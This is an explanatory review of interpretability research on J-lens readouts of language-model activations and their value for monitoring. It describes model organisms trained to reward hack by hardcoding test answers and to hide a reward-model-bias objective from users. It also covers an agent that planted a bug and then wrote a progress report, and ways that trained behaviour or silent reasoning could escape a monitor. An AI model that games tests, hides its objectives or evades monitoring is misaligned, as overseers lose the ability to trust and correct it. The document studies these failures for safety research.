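Suppose a readout for a customer-service model shows "user", "deceive" and "developer" together. A user may have written a message to trick the model into breaking the developer's rules, and the model has detected the trick. Or the developer may have instructed the model to hide a fee from users. The operator should block the user in the first case and investigate the developer in the second, but the list of concepts is the same in both. The list also doesn't show whether the model intends to help with the deception or refuse.

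Adding roles to the list wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a model represented the user's trick at one position in the text as the sum

user + deceiver + developer + deceived.

If the developer were deceiving the user instead, the activation would be identical because it would be the sum of the same four vectors. A model can avoid this by storing each person and role at a different position. It could also use combined directions, such as one for "user as deceiver", or a separate set of directions for each person.

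Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models link entities through matching vectors at separate positions in the text. They gave LLaMA-30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The activation at each name is approximately the sum of a vector for the person and a binding vector, which marks the pair the person belongs to. The activation at each country has a matching binding vector. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose binding vector matches Bob's.

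The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second binding vectors by averaging over many texts. They then swapped the binding vectors without changing the people or countries.

| Edit | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' binding vectors | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's binding vectors | 0.00 | 0.01 |
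| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same edit to the countries with random vectors | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Either exchange alone made the model match Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Making both exchanges restored the original pairs, which is strong evidence that the vectors work by matching. A list of people and countries would presumably be the same in every row, even though the model's answers are reversed in two of the rows.

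Binding vectors have no obvious ordinary name, since they mean something like "pair number two". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a set of directions that mainly encodes the order in which people and their attributes appear, and showed that models use it for binding. Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they also found that a model used another method on a question-answering task.

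### Two people at one position

Models can also store information about two people at the same position. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and recorded the activation at the end of every sentence. They trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far. The probe could learn several sets of directions, which they call slots, and choose between them for each character. It was right 29.7% of the time with one slot and 47.0% with two, compared with about 7% for guessing.

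One slot held the trait of the character the text was currently describing, and another held the trait of the previous character. The two slots used nearly unrelated directions. If the text describes Alice as tall and then turns to Bob, "tall" has one direction in the sentences about Alice and a different one in the sentences about Bob. A probe trained only on the first direction would probably miss the second.

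SAE labels can go wrong for the same reason. An entry for "the previous character is tall" would be active in sentences about Bob, so a labelling model that reads those sentences might describe the entry as being about Bob.

The model doesn't use both slots for every question. Bogdan and Lindsey replaced activations with ones from texts where the characters had different traits. When the question was whether anyone in the story was tall, changing the activations in Alice's sentence affected the answer, but changing the record of Alice in Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The model did use this second record to work out who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. So a probe can find information that the model uses for some questions but not others.

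Some sentences put two relations at one position. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", both Alice and Bob are related to "food". When a second sentence reversed the roles for drinks, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance at recalling who prepared or consumed what. Much larger open models also regularly made mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were usually right. Most models were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence. Nobody knows how the stronger models do this, so a readout designed around how weaker models do it might not work on the stronger ones.

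In conversations where the user and the model took turns describing characters, the slots depended on who was speaking. Neither the user nor the model had a permanent slot, even when they described themselves, so a monitor also has no fixed place to look for the user.

A monitor that reads only the final token can miss information held at other positions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to look for the contents of several boxes after objects had moved between them. In Llama-3.1-70B, the final token did not consistently hold the contents of all the boxes, so a monitor would have to collect them from several positions.

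### Reading roles from the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space holds relations as well as concepts. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on three open models. They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted on whom, who was mentioned first and the grammatical construction. They then used a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the end of each sentence, whether a given person was acting or being acted on.

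| What the probe could read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| The activation without its J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The J-space part, from 16 J-lens vectors | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Chance is 50%. The models clearly had the information, but the J-space part contained no more of it than 16 random directions did. More flexible probes, which can detect products of directions, didn't change this. The J-lens words that Dawlah and colleagues list for these sentences are partly noise and partly grammatical terms such as "noun" and "Passive".

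The probe read the sentence before the model had seen any question about it. The roles might enter the J-space later, when the model needs them for an answer. Some evidence also suggests that the J-space contributes to binding even when a probe can't read the relation from it. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active J-lens directions at a person's name lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%. Accuracy on a control question about the same people stayed at 92%, and removing random directions had almost no effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

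The probes on the whole activation also have a serious weakness. When Dawlah and colleagues trained them on two pairs of people and tested them on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, with or without the J-space part. So the probes had not learned a general direction for "the one who acts". They may have learned something closer to "the doctor acts on the nurse", which would help little with a relation that nobody has trained a probe on.

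Other readouts may do better. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built propositional probes to detect whole statements in the full activation, and the oracle lens produces phrases, which can express a relation. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest using slots to check whether a user's opinion is still influencing a model that claims to reason independently. This is only a proposal so far, and their experiments used lists of fictional characters.

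### How far single directions can go

Most features worth monitoring may be single directions. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of SAE entries in GPT-2 and found few that they could interpret as multi-dimensional concepts. Their method may have missed some, but they also think there may not be many. A circular feature takes only two directions, so researchers who know about it can read it easily.

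Results on Mueller and colleagues' artificial sentences also support this view. Linear probes for values such as "past tense" predicted those values accurately but were at chance on the other properties. Separate directions were enough to read all four properties, even though changing one feature often affected several.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) measured how much combinations of features add to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Claflin trained an SAE on a 3-billion-parameter model, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's errors from its active features. Correcting the SAE's output with these predictions reduced the errors by 23%. Weighted sums of features supplied 95.5% of the correction, and products of pairs of features supplied 4.5%. Claflin argues that the products still matter, because editing one of the learned combinations had a small effect on the model's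 outputs that depended on both formality and emotion. The result comes from one layer of one model, and a small share of the correction could still be important for the model's behaviour.

The case for single directions is good for topics, tenses and countries, but much weaker for relations. Dawlah and colleagues' probes are linear, so even a role can be a single direction for a particular pair of people. However, covering every combination takes many directions. With ten possible parties and twenty actions, a list of separate concepts needs 30 entries, while a list of who does what to whom needs 10 × 9 × 20 = 1,800. An SAE could in principle learn these combinations, but each is rarer than its parts, and training tends to leave out rare concepts.

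## Computations that bypass the readable part

A concept can appear clearly in the readout but play no part in what the model is doing. A model can also use information that has an ordinary one-word name without that word appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues found both in Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model several tasks that depend on the same piece of information, swapped that information in the J-space, and checked which answers changed.

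### A Spanish passage with "French" swapped in

In the first experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a short Spanish passage that never mentioned its language. It then did one of four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on the language, continuing the passage, or checking whether the passage changes language partway through. The researchers swapped the strengths of the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" on the question's tokens.

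| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Check for a change of language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

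"Spanish" was among the top three words in the readout for all four kinds of task. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared about equally often in each kind of task, so the readout did not show which answers depended on it. When the model had to name the language or reason from it, its answers changed to match the swapped-in language on nearly every trial. The swap had little effect on how the model continued the passage or detected the inserted sentence.

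*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the research, describes this as two routes for using the same fact. The first supports ordinary language processing. The swap disrupted only the second, which makes "Spanish" available for reports and flexible reasoning.

The comparison is convincing because the edit was the same in every task. If the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" had been bad, the swap wouldn't have turned García Márquez into Hugo. But the researchers edited only the question, not the passage. While the model writes its continuation, attention can still bring in information from all the Spanish words before it. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on a readable "Spanish" at the question, but it might still depend on readable content within the passage.

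The inserted sentence is weaker evidence. A model can notice one French sentence among Spanish ones by comparing the sentences with each other, without identifying either language. A model that mistook the passage for French would still find a mixture of languages, so "Yes" would be the right answer either way.

### A line length that never appears as a number

Plain text often has line breaks that keep each line within a fixed width. To continue such text properly, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although the text never states the number. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages of this kind and asked it to continue them, to state the line length, or to give the first letter of the line length spelled out as a word.

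In one example, the model continued the passage and broke the line at about the right column, but no number appeared among the top three words of the readout at any position in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the length, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although its answer contained no number.

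The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position. The stated length changed from 46 to 65, close to the 66 expected from an exact shift, and the first letter changed from "F" to "S", but the line break stayed where it was. The same pattern appeared in eleven passages.

The swap's failure to move the line break is weak evidence. If "46" has strength 0.02 and "66" has strength 0.01, exchanging them changes almost nothing. The correct line break is better evidence, because the model must have had the length in some form to place it, and that form didn't show up as a number in the readout.

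The J-lens probably misses the count because it detects only dispositions to say a word. The model uses the character count to wrap lines, so the count mainly affects the chance of a line break and very rarely leads the model to write "46". A direction for that count could be strong and precise and still have little overlap with the J-lens vector for "46".

In the swaps that worked, J-lens vectors for numbers redirected the model's answers, so the earlier failures with number words don't show that these vectors are useless. One difference is that this edit moved ten neighbouring numbers together. If the model represents a length of 46 partly through the vectors for 45 and 47, moving the whole group would capture more of that representation than swapping one number.

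Grammar gives similar results. When Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. They found the same pattern with the past tense, dialect, formality, singular and plural, and tone. For instance, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" whether or not the readout mentioned the dialect. These tests involved no swaps, so they show that the label was missing but not what editing it would have done.

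### Why the two cases matter differently to a monitor

While the model continues the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the readout, but the model isn't using it to write. A monitor that reports "Spanish" is right about what the model represents, but someone could easily conclude, wrongly, that this representation is driving the output. Editing the J-space to fix a problem is riskier. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changes the readout and what the model says about the passage, but the model keeps writing Spanish. In the same way, removing "sabotage" from the readable part might give a clean readout and an innocent answer while the model keeps writing the same code, so the operator would have to check the code itself.

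While the model wraps lines, it uses the line length, but a monitor that relies on the readout can't detect it. Asking the model a direct question can make the line length show up in the readout, but the operator has to know what to ask, and the question changes the model's task.

The number that appears after a question about line length may also come from a new calculation. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, interpret the line-length result as information the model already used automatically becoming openly accessible. But they also mention earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it found the sum. A model could likewise use one internal count to break lines and produce another when asked for the length. The successful swap shows that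 the number that appears after the question controls the answer, but not that it also controls the line breaks.

### Imagined Python and real past tense

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the model's representation changes when the readout does. They showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. For comparison, they used the same JavaScript without that instruction, and matching code actually written in Python. They also told the model to imagine present-tense sentences in the past tense, nouns as verbs, and lowercase words in capitals, with the same kinds of comparison. Each category had 24 examples.

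They took two measurements on the text itself. The first was how strongly the J-lens vectors for words such as "python" and "past" were active. The second came from a linear probe for the property. They built the probe by subtracting the average activation on texts without the property from the average on texts with it, then removing the part of that difference that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce, so the probe measured only information outside the J-space.

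The instruction to imagine Python raised "python" in the readout but left the probe near its usual value. Across the four categories, such instructions typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations, while the probe stayed within about one. Texts that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations.

An actual past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Someone looking only at the top words would have missed the past tense there, but found it in a present-tense sentence that the model was told to reimagine.

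The Python probe hardly moved, which is unsurprising because the braces and keywords of JavaScript were still in the text and the model still had to represent them. The more useful finding is that "python" could rise in the readout without most of what normally accompanies Python code. A monitor could use this by combining the J-lens with a probe for actual deception outside the J-space. If "deception" appeared in the J-lens but the probe stayed low, the model might only be reading or thinking about deception. However, someone would have to build the probe beforehand.

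### What survives when the readable part is suppressed

The experiments so far each edited one piece of information. To test more broadly which tasks need the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its strongest contents, whatever they were. At each token, over a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They spared the vectors for the ten tokens the unedited model was most likely to write next, because removing those could stop the model from giving its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers.

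Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to near zero. On ordinary text, it disturbed the model's predictions much less at most positions. Where it did make a difference, the model wrote fluent but generic text. For example, it could no longer use the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a speech.

The researchers then ran fourteen tests, and compared the results with those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without any ablation.

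| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tests |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU); picking the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD); classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) |
| Falls well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher; completing analogies; summarising; general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA); multi-hop questions; translating; writing sonnets |
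| Depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning | Mathematical word problems (GSM8K), tested once with written reasoning and once without; much more robust with it |

In most of the tests where the model still performs well, it chooses between a few options or copies its answer from the text. Most of the tests where its performance collapses require it to work something out and then produce the words itself.

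Written reasoning protects arithmetic from ablation because the text can hold the intermediate results. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, a model has to compute 21 and then 42 without writing either, and ablation can remove them. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21", it can read 21 from the text when it needs to double it, so each written step requires only one short calculation.

The design of the ablation probably adds to this advantage. The ablation skips the ten tokens most likely to come next, so it leaves "21" in place when the model is about to write it, but can remove it when the model has to hold 21 silently while working out 49. The difference between the two versions of the mathematics test may therefore overstate how much less a model needs the J-space when it writes its steps down.

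The experiment removed only ten J-space vectors at a time, and only in some of the layers, while about 25 are usually active in the layers where the lens works. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore overstates the procedure when it describes it as "deleting the J-space entirely". If performance on a task collapses, the task depends on the removed directions or on something that overlaps with them, but a model that can still do the task may be using readable content that the ablation left in place.

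*J-Space* points out that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can make the model's writing incoherent, so the separation between the two kinds of task isn't absolute. If the model then failed a task, it would be hard to tell whether the task needed the J-space or the ablation had damaged the model more widely.

### What "automatic" means here

In everyday use, a skill is automatic once a person has practised it until it takes no thought. Gurnee and colleagues suggest calling a computation automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, which in practice means that its result stays the same when someone removes or swaps the relevant content. They acknowledge that this only partly matches what is automatic for people. Under their definition, the statement "automatic computations bypass the J-space" is necessarily true, so the experiments can only show which computations fit the definition.

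Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the everyday meaning of "automatic". Language models get a lot of practice at translation during training, but their translation collapses when researchers suppress the J-space. Performance on the multiple-choice exam survives the suppression while performance on the trivia test doesn't, even though exam questions can be harder. Gurnee and colleagues give one-step factual recall as an example of an automatic task, and many trivia questions seem to need little else. The answer format may explain part of this, since a multiple-choice question already contains the right answer and the model only has to recognise it.

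The same kind of task can also be automatic in one model and not in another. Qwen3.6-27B still answered most of its questions correctly when Wang and Reid removed ten J-lens directions, so those answers were automatic by the definition. In Anthropic's test, however, Sonnet 4.5 nearly always failed the two-hop questions. Qwen may have answered by a more direct route, or the lens may have found the wrong directions in that model.

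Even within one model, the effect of removing a concept's vector depends on which layers researchers edit. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one, and used 63 items on which it could do both reliably. When they removed the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the early part of the readable layers, the model could still name the concept. But when told to name something else, it gave the implied concept about five times as often as before. Removing the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say the word in either task.

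So naming France is automatic with respect to the earlier of these layers but not the later ones, and avoiding the word depends on both the concept and the layer. Removing the vector for another concept of the same category had a much smaller effect on avoidance, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. This is encouraging for monitoring because, at least in this simple task, the model needed a readable representation of a word to deliberately keep it out of its answer.

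Gurnee and colleagues propose that, in general, the J-space is involved when a model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for. The line-length experiment fits this pattern. Breaking a line always uses the count in the same way, while finding the first letter of the count is an unusual task that the model has to work out when asked. But they say they have "no way of predicting in advance" whether an arbitrary computation will involve the J-space, and they chose their main examples because the difference between flexible and automatic computation seemed clear. An operator therefore can't tell from a description of a behaviour, including a harmful one that training has reinforced, whether the J-lens would show it.

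### Whether a poor lens could give the same results

A swap can fail because the model isn't using the concept or because the edit changed too little of the concept's representation. Most of a typical concept vector lies outside the J-space, so replacing the readable part of "Spanish" may leave a much larger part unchanged, and the model could be using that part to continue the passage.

By the definition, this would still count as an automatic computation, but it is less clear what we could conclude about the model. In their part of Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", the set of representations the model actually uses as a shared workspace. The W-space might contain a single representation of "dog" where the vocabulary has several tokens, and a separate one for a dog that is doing something to someone.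 If the J-space captures only part of the W-space, some computations that seem to bypass the workspace may simply use a part of it that the lens can't read. A monitor misses the information in either case, but a better lens would help only if the information is in the W-space.

Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for edits than for readings. If the J-lens vector points in slightly the wrong direction, an ablation removes only part of the concept, and a push along the vector also adds the error to the activation. In Qwen3.6-27B, for example, pushing activations away from the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" made the model worse at recognising puns and verse, but removing the same directions had little effect. A researcher who tried only ablation would have classified the computation as automatic, but the stronger push suggested that the model was using those directions.

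There are several reasons to expect such errors. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* points out that a Jacobian describes small changes near the activation where researchers compute it, but a swap can make a large one. The averaging can also add noise, as Yan and colleagues found. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) emphasizes the shape of the region where a model's activations lie. If this region is a curved surface, the Jacobian can be split into the effects of moving along the surface and of moving off it. Moving off the surface takes the model into states that real text may never produce, so a lens that mixes the two effects could point partly in directions that play no role in normal use.

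If the lens works poorly on a model, as it did in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, almost everything the model does could look automatic. A swap that left the output unchanged would then be very weak evidence about how the model works.

This explanation is less convincing for Sonnet 4.5, because the vectors that failed to change the continuation did change the model's answers about the language. A generally bad vector should have failed at both. The continuation may still need a stronger intervention, because every Spanish word in the passage makes more Spanish likely, while the choice of an author depends on one piece of information. As with the number words, researchers could test this by building a full vector without the J-lens and swapping its readable and unreadable parts separately, in this case throughout the passage and the question. If only the unreadable part made the model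 continue in French, that would be much stronger evidence of a separate route.

In the line-length case, the readout contained no numbers, so a failed edit is not the main concern. The J-lens could read numbers in the same passages when the question called for them, and swaps along its number vectors worked. An imperfect lens could still have missed a count in another form, but the model evidently used at least one form of the count to wrap lines and another to answer questions.

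Independent evidence also suggests that the unreadable part can affect a model that can't report it. In a forum comment on Anthropic's research, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors into readable and unreadable parts and planting each in Llama-70B. The model denied having a planted thought when it received only the unreadable part, but Viswanath found that this part still had a causal effect. Viswanath examined its contents with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose and doesn't depend on the J-lens. The account is brief and covers only one model, but it is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that Sonnet 4.5 rarely reported the unreadable part of a planted concept. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing outside the J-space is influencing it.

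## Whether trained habits can run without being read

Sonnet 4.5 can continue a Spanish passage and wrap lines at the right width without using readable content for either. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a harmful behaviour might work the same way. If training reinforced the behaviour until it became a fixed circuit, the model could carry it out while the J-lens showed nothing unusual. They have not demonstrated this in any model.

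### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if some computations run without the relevant J-space content, practice makes them run that way, and a misaligned behaviour can get enough practice. The experiments support only the first condition. They compared different tasks in a finished model, so they can't show that continuing Spanish text ever depended on a readable "Spanish". The model may have done it without the J-space since early in training. Practice alone isn't enough either, since translation collapsed under ablation.

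Nanda's explanation of why readable directions exist makes it plausible that a trained habit could run without using one. If many circuits produce and use the concept "basketball", sharing one direction for it is efficient. But a circuit that gets the concept from only one other circuit doesn't need the shared direction, and a habit could be a narrow connection of this kind.

Suppose training rewards a model for passing tests, and the model sometimes cheats by writing code that just returns the expected answers. At first it may have to detect the tests, work out that fixed answers would pass, and decide not to mention this. After 100,000 rewarded attempts, a test might trigger the cheating code directly, without a concept such as "cheat" in between. This is less plausible when the model lies to a particular person about a new subject, because it would have to work out the details each time.

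### Deception words on ordinary coding requests

Gurnee and colleagues found signs of the implanted fault when they applied the J-lens to each of two model organisms. One had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Its training began with synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat at coding, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat on a large share of them. It also became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained directly. Safety training then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as a coding agent.

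The researchers compared four checkpoints, copies of the model from different stages of training, on 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the top ten in the readout at the start of each response.

| Checkpoint | Deception words when the response begins with "I" |
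|---|---|
| Baseline, without the documents or reinforcement learning | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding | Stronger |
| After safety training | Weaker, but still present |

One prompt asked for a function that checks credit card numbers and included no test to cheat on. The baseline's top words included "code" and "request", while the other three checkpoints' top words included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

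These words became more frequent during reinforcement learning, whereas they might be expected to fade if reinforcement turned cheating into a silent habit. This is some evidence against the habit argument, but it isn't very strong. The comparison has only one checkpoint between the start of reinforcement learning and the safety training, so the words could have peaked and begun to fade before that checkpoint. The documents had also put the words into the readout before any reinforcement. A model that learns to cheat from written descriptions may connect the behaviour with those words more closely than one that discovers it by trial and error.

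None of the checkpoints showed the words on non-coding prompts. That fits a fault specific to coding, but an auditor who tried only chat prompts would have found nothing. Nanda was not particularly impressed by the detection, suspecting that this sort of broad misalignment has a prominent direction that many methods could find.

### A hidden objective that shows up in arithmetic

The other organism impressed Nanda much more. It believes that reward models, which score a model's responses during training, have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It tries to satisfy these biases and hides this from users.

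Gurnee and colleagues checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words at the start of the model organism's responses. Both appeared consistently on prompts that invited the behaviour, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. They were slightly less frequent, but still common, when the researchers asked the model about itself or gave it an unrelated question such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the objective, and the researchers found neither in the organism when they used the logit lens.

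The model doesn't need its hidden objective to multiply 17 by 23, so on such prompts, at least, the words are probably a lasting trace of the training and not steps in a decision. A monitor can still use this trace, but the trace doesn't show that the model relies on "reward" or "bias" when it adds chocolate to a recipe. Testing that would require removing the words and checking whether the model still added chocolate. The researchers did not report such a test for either organism.

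They also knew what both faults were when they chose which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to pick out "bias" from a list that also contains "assistant", "chat" and "bot". The list could still help the auditor form a hypothesis, which Nanda considers the lens's main use. The harder problem is whether an unintended fault would leave such a clear trace.

### Traces of narrow training

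Nanda suspects that training model organisms distorts their activations, for instance by making a model constantly represent the narrow subject it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong evidence of this in 33 organisms, based on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each organism and its original model on the same random web text and averaged the differences between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used the model to translate these averages into words.

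At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the training, although the web text did not. One organism had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent that received these results, along with samples of text produced by adding the differences back into the model, identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results or samples did so for 39%, even though it could send the models 50 prompts instead of five.

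Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake constantly. When they reversed the resulting shift in the activations, the trained models predicted their training data less well, and two of the three models tested predicted unrelated text better. Adding one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

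Training on more examples also left stronger traces, making the fault easier to read, which again goes against the habit argument. But the models trained on fewer examples had also learned the intended false facts less well, so the comparison covers a period when the model is still learning. A habit would be more likely to form later, when the behaviour is already reliable and training continues to reinforce it.

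### The same behaviour, harder to read

A trace may be weak because the fault itself is weak. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training of its organisms until those with the same fault showed it about equally often. The faults were harmless, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The study built 61 organisms from two models of about a billion parameters, using seven training methods, and tried to detect the faults with several tools, including the J-lens.

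The tools detected a fault much more easily after some training methods than others, even though the behaviour was equally frequent. One method included the examples in a stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. This is closer to how a fault would arise in practice, and it often produced models whose faults were among the hardest to detect. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, unlike in the experiments of Minder and colleagues.

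The largest drop came from distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns from an organism's outputs. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, identified the fault 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms and 16.3% in students. The rate was 5.6% for students of organisms that had learned by comparing better and worse responses. The J-lens showed a similar trend on the students that Szablewski and colleagues tested with it. The drop may have occurred because the original organisms picked up an unnatural style from their training data, while the students learned from more ordinary-looking responses.

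This weakens the case that the J-lens would reveal a naturally acquired fault, because an organism's readability can depend largely on how researchers built it. It isn't evidence that the less readable organisms run on habit. Their behaviour could still depend on J-space content the tests didn't detect, and the students hadn't necessarily practised the behaviour more than their teachers had.

### Training a model to reflect

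Gurnee and colleagues tested in one case whether readable words cause a trained behaviour, but the behaviour was a good one. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through ten thousand tasks and asked it to reflect on questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be. To produce example answers, they showed it principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. They then trained Haiku to write these reflections without seeing the principles. They graded only the reflections during training, not how Haiku carried out the tasks.

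Afterwards, the model was more honest even when nobody asked it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and the model had to write a progress report. The other used 100 scenarios in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Scores in both tests ran from 0 (most honest) to 1 (least honest).

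Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more prominent in the readout before the model wrote anything. The researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 176 such words in the fabrication test and 63 in the deception test.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original model, words removed | Trained model, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
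| Deception | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training lowered the fabrication score by 0.18, and removing the readable words reversed 0.15 of that. The same removal didn't change the original model's score, so it doesn't simply make a model less honest in general. This is good evidence that most of the improvement depended on those words.

Removing the words undid 0.18 of the 0.33 improvement on deception, or a little over half. That estimate may be too high, because the same edit also made the original model more deceptive. With the words removed from both models, the trained one still scored 0.25 lower than the original, about three quarters of the difference made by training. The improvement that remained may depend on readable words that weren't on the list, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

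The deception result is therefore compatible with a trained behaviour that runs partly outside the J-space. But reflection training is a favourable case for the lens, since it teaches a model to say certain words and the lens finds dispositions to say words. The reflection experiment also didn't vary the amount of practice. Nanda thinks several theories of how models work could have motivated reflection training, so its success is little evidence for the theory behind the J-lens.

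Removing the words may also make the report less honest simply because the model is less able to write "honestly" or "truth", and each sentence it writes influences the next. Nanda raises this problem about similar experiments, in which researchers removed words about being tested and then let the model write freely.

### How deliberate steps could become silent

Training can teach a model to skip its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes the basic method. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write 48, then 360, and then the answer, 408. The researchers then remove the written steps one at a time, training the model further after each removal, until it writes only 408.

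The steps may then move from the text into the activations. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that probes detected the intermediate results one after another in successive layers of a model with this training. They could hardly detect the middle results in a model that was only told to answer without writing its steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) likewise describes a three-layer model in which the logit lens showed the intermediate value of a two-step problem before the answer.

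A model can also keep computing intermediate steps after training stops rewarding them. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly was trained first with feedback on every step, then for another 1,000 updates with feedback only on the answer. It still held the correct intermediate answer in 625 of 640 cases. When the researchers ran it for longer than a problem needed, 93.0% of the extra states contained the correct next step, so the model was still applying the rule repeatedly rather than looking up answers. However, 1,000 updates may be too few for a shortcut to replace the steps.

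In other cases, the steps disappear altogether. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved this for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd. For the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, the written steps are the running answers: odd, odd, even, odd. By the end of the training, their simplified one-layer transformer computes

parity = σ(1 + 0 + 1 + 1) = σ(3) = 1,

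where σ gives 1 for odd whole numbers and 0 for even ones. The model adds all the bits at once, so the running answers no longer exist anywhere in the computation, and no readout could find them. In their experiments with ordinary transformers, even one layer was sometimes enough to replace a long series of written steps, and making the models wider helped more than making them deeper.

The outcome depends on the model's design and training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also analyses parity, but in a setting where each layer combines the previous layer's partial results, so intermediate answers remain in the activations. Even if a probe can find a step there, the J-lens may not be able to read it. After practice, the lens could therefore miss a step either because the model represents it differently or because the model no longer needs it.

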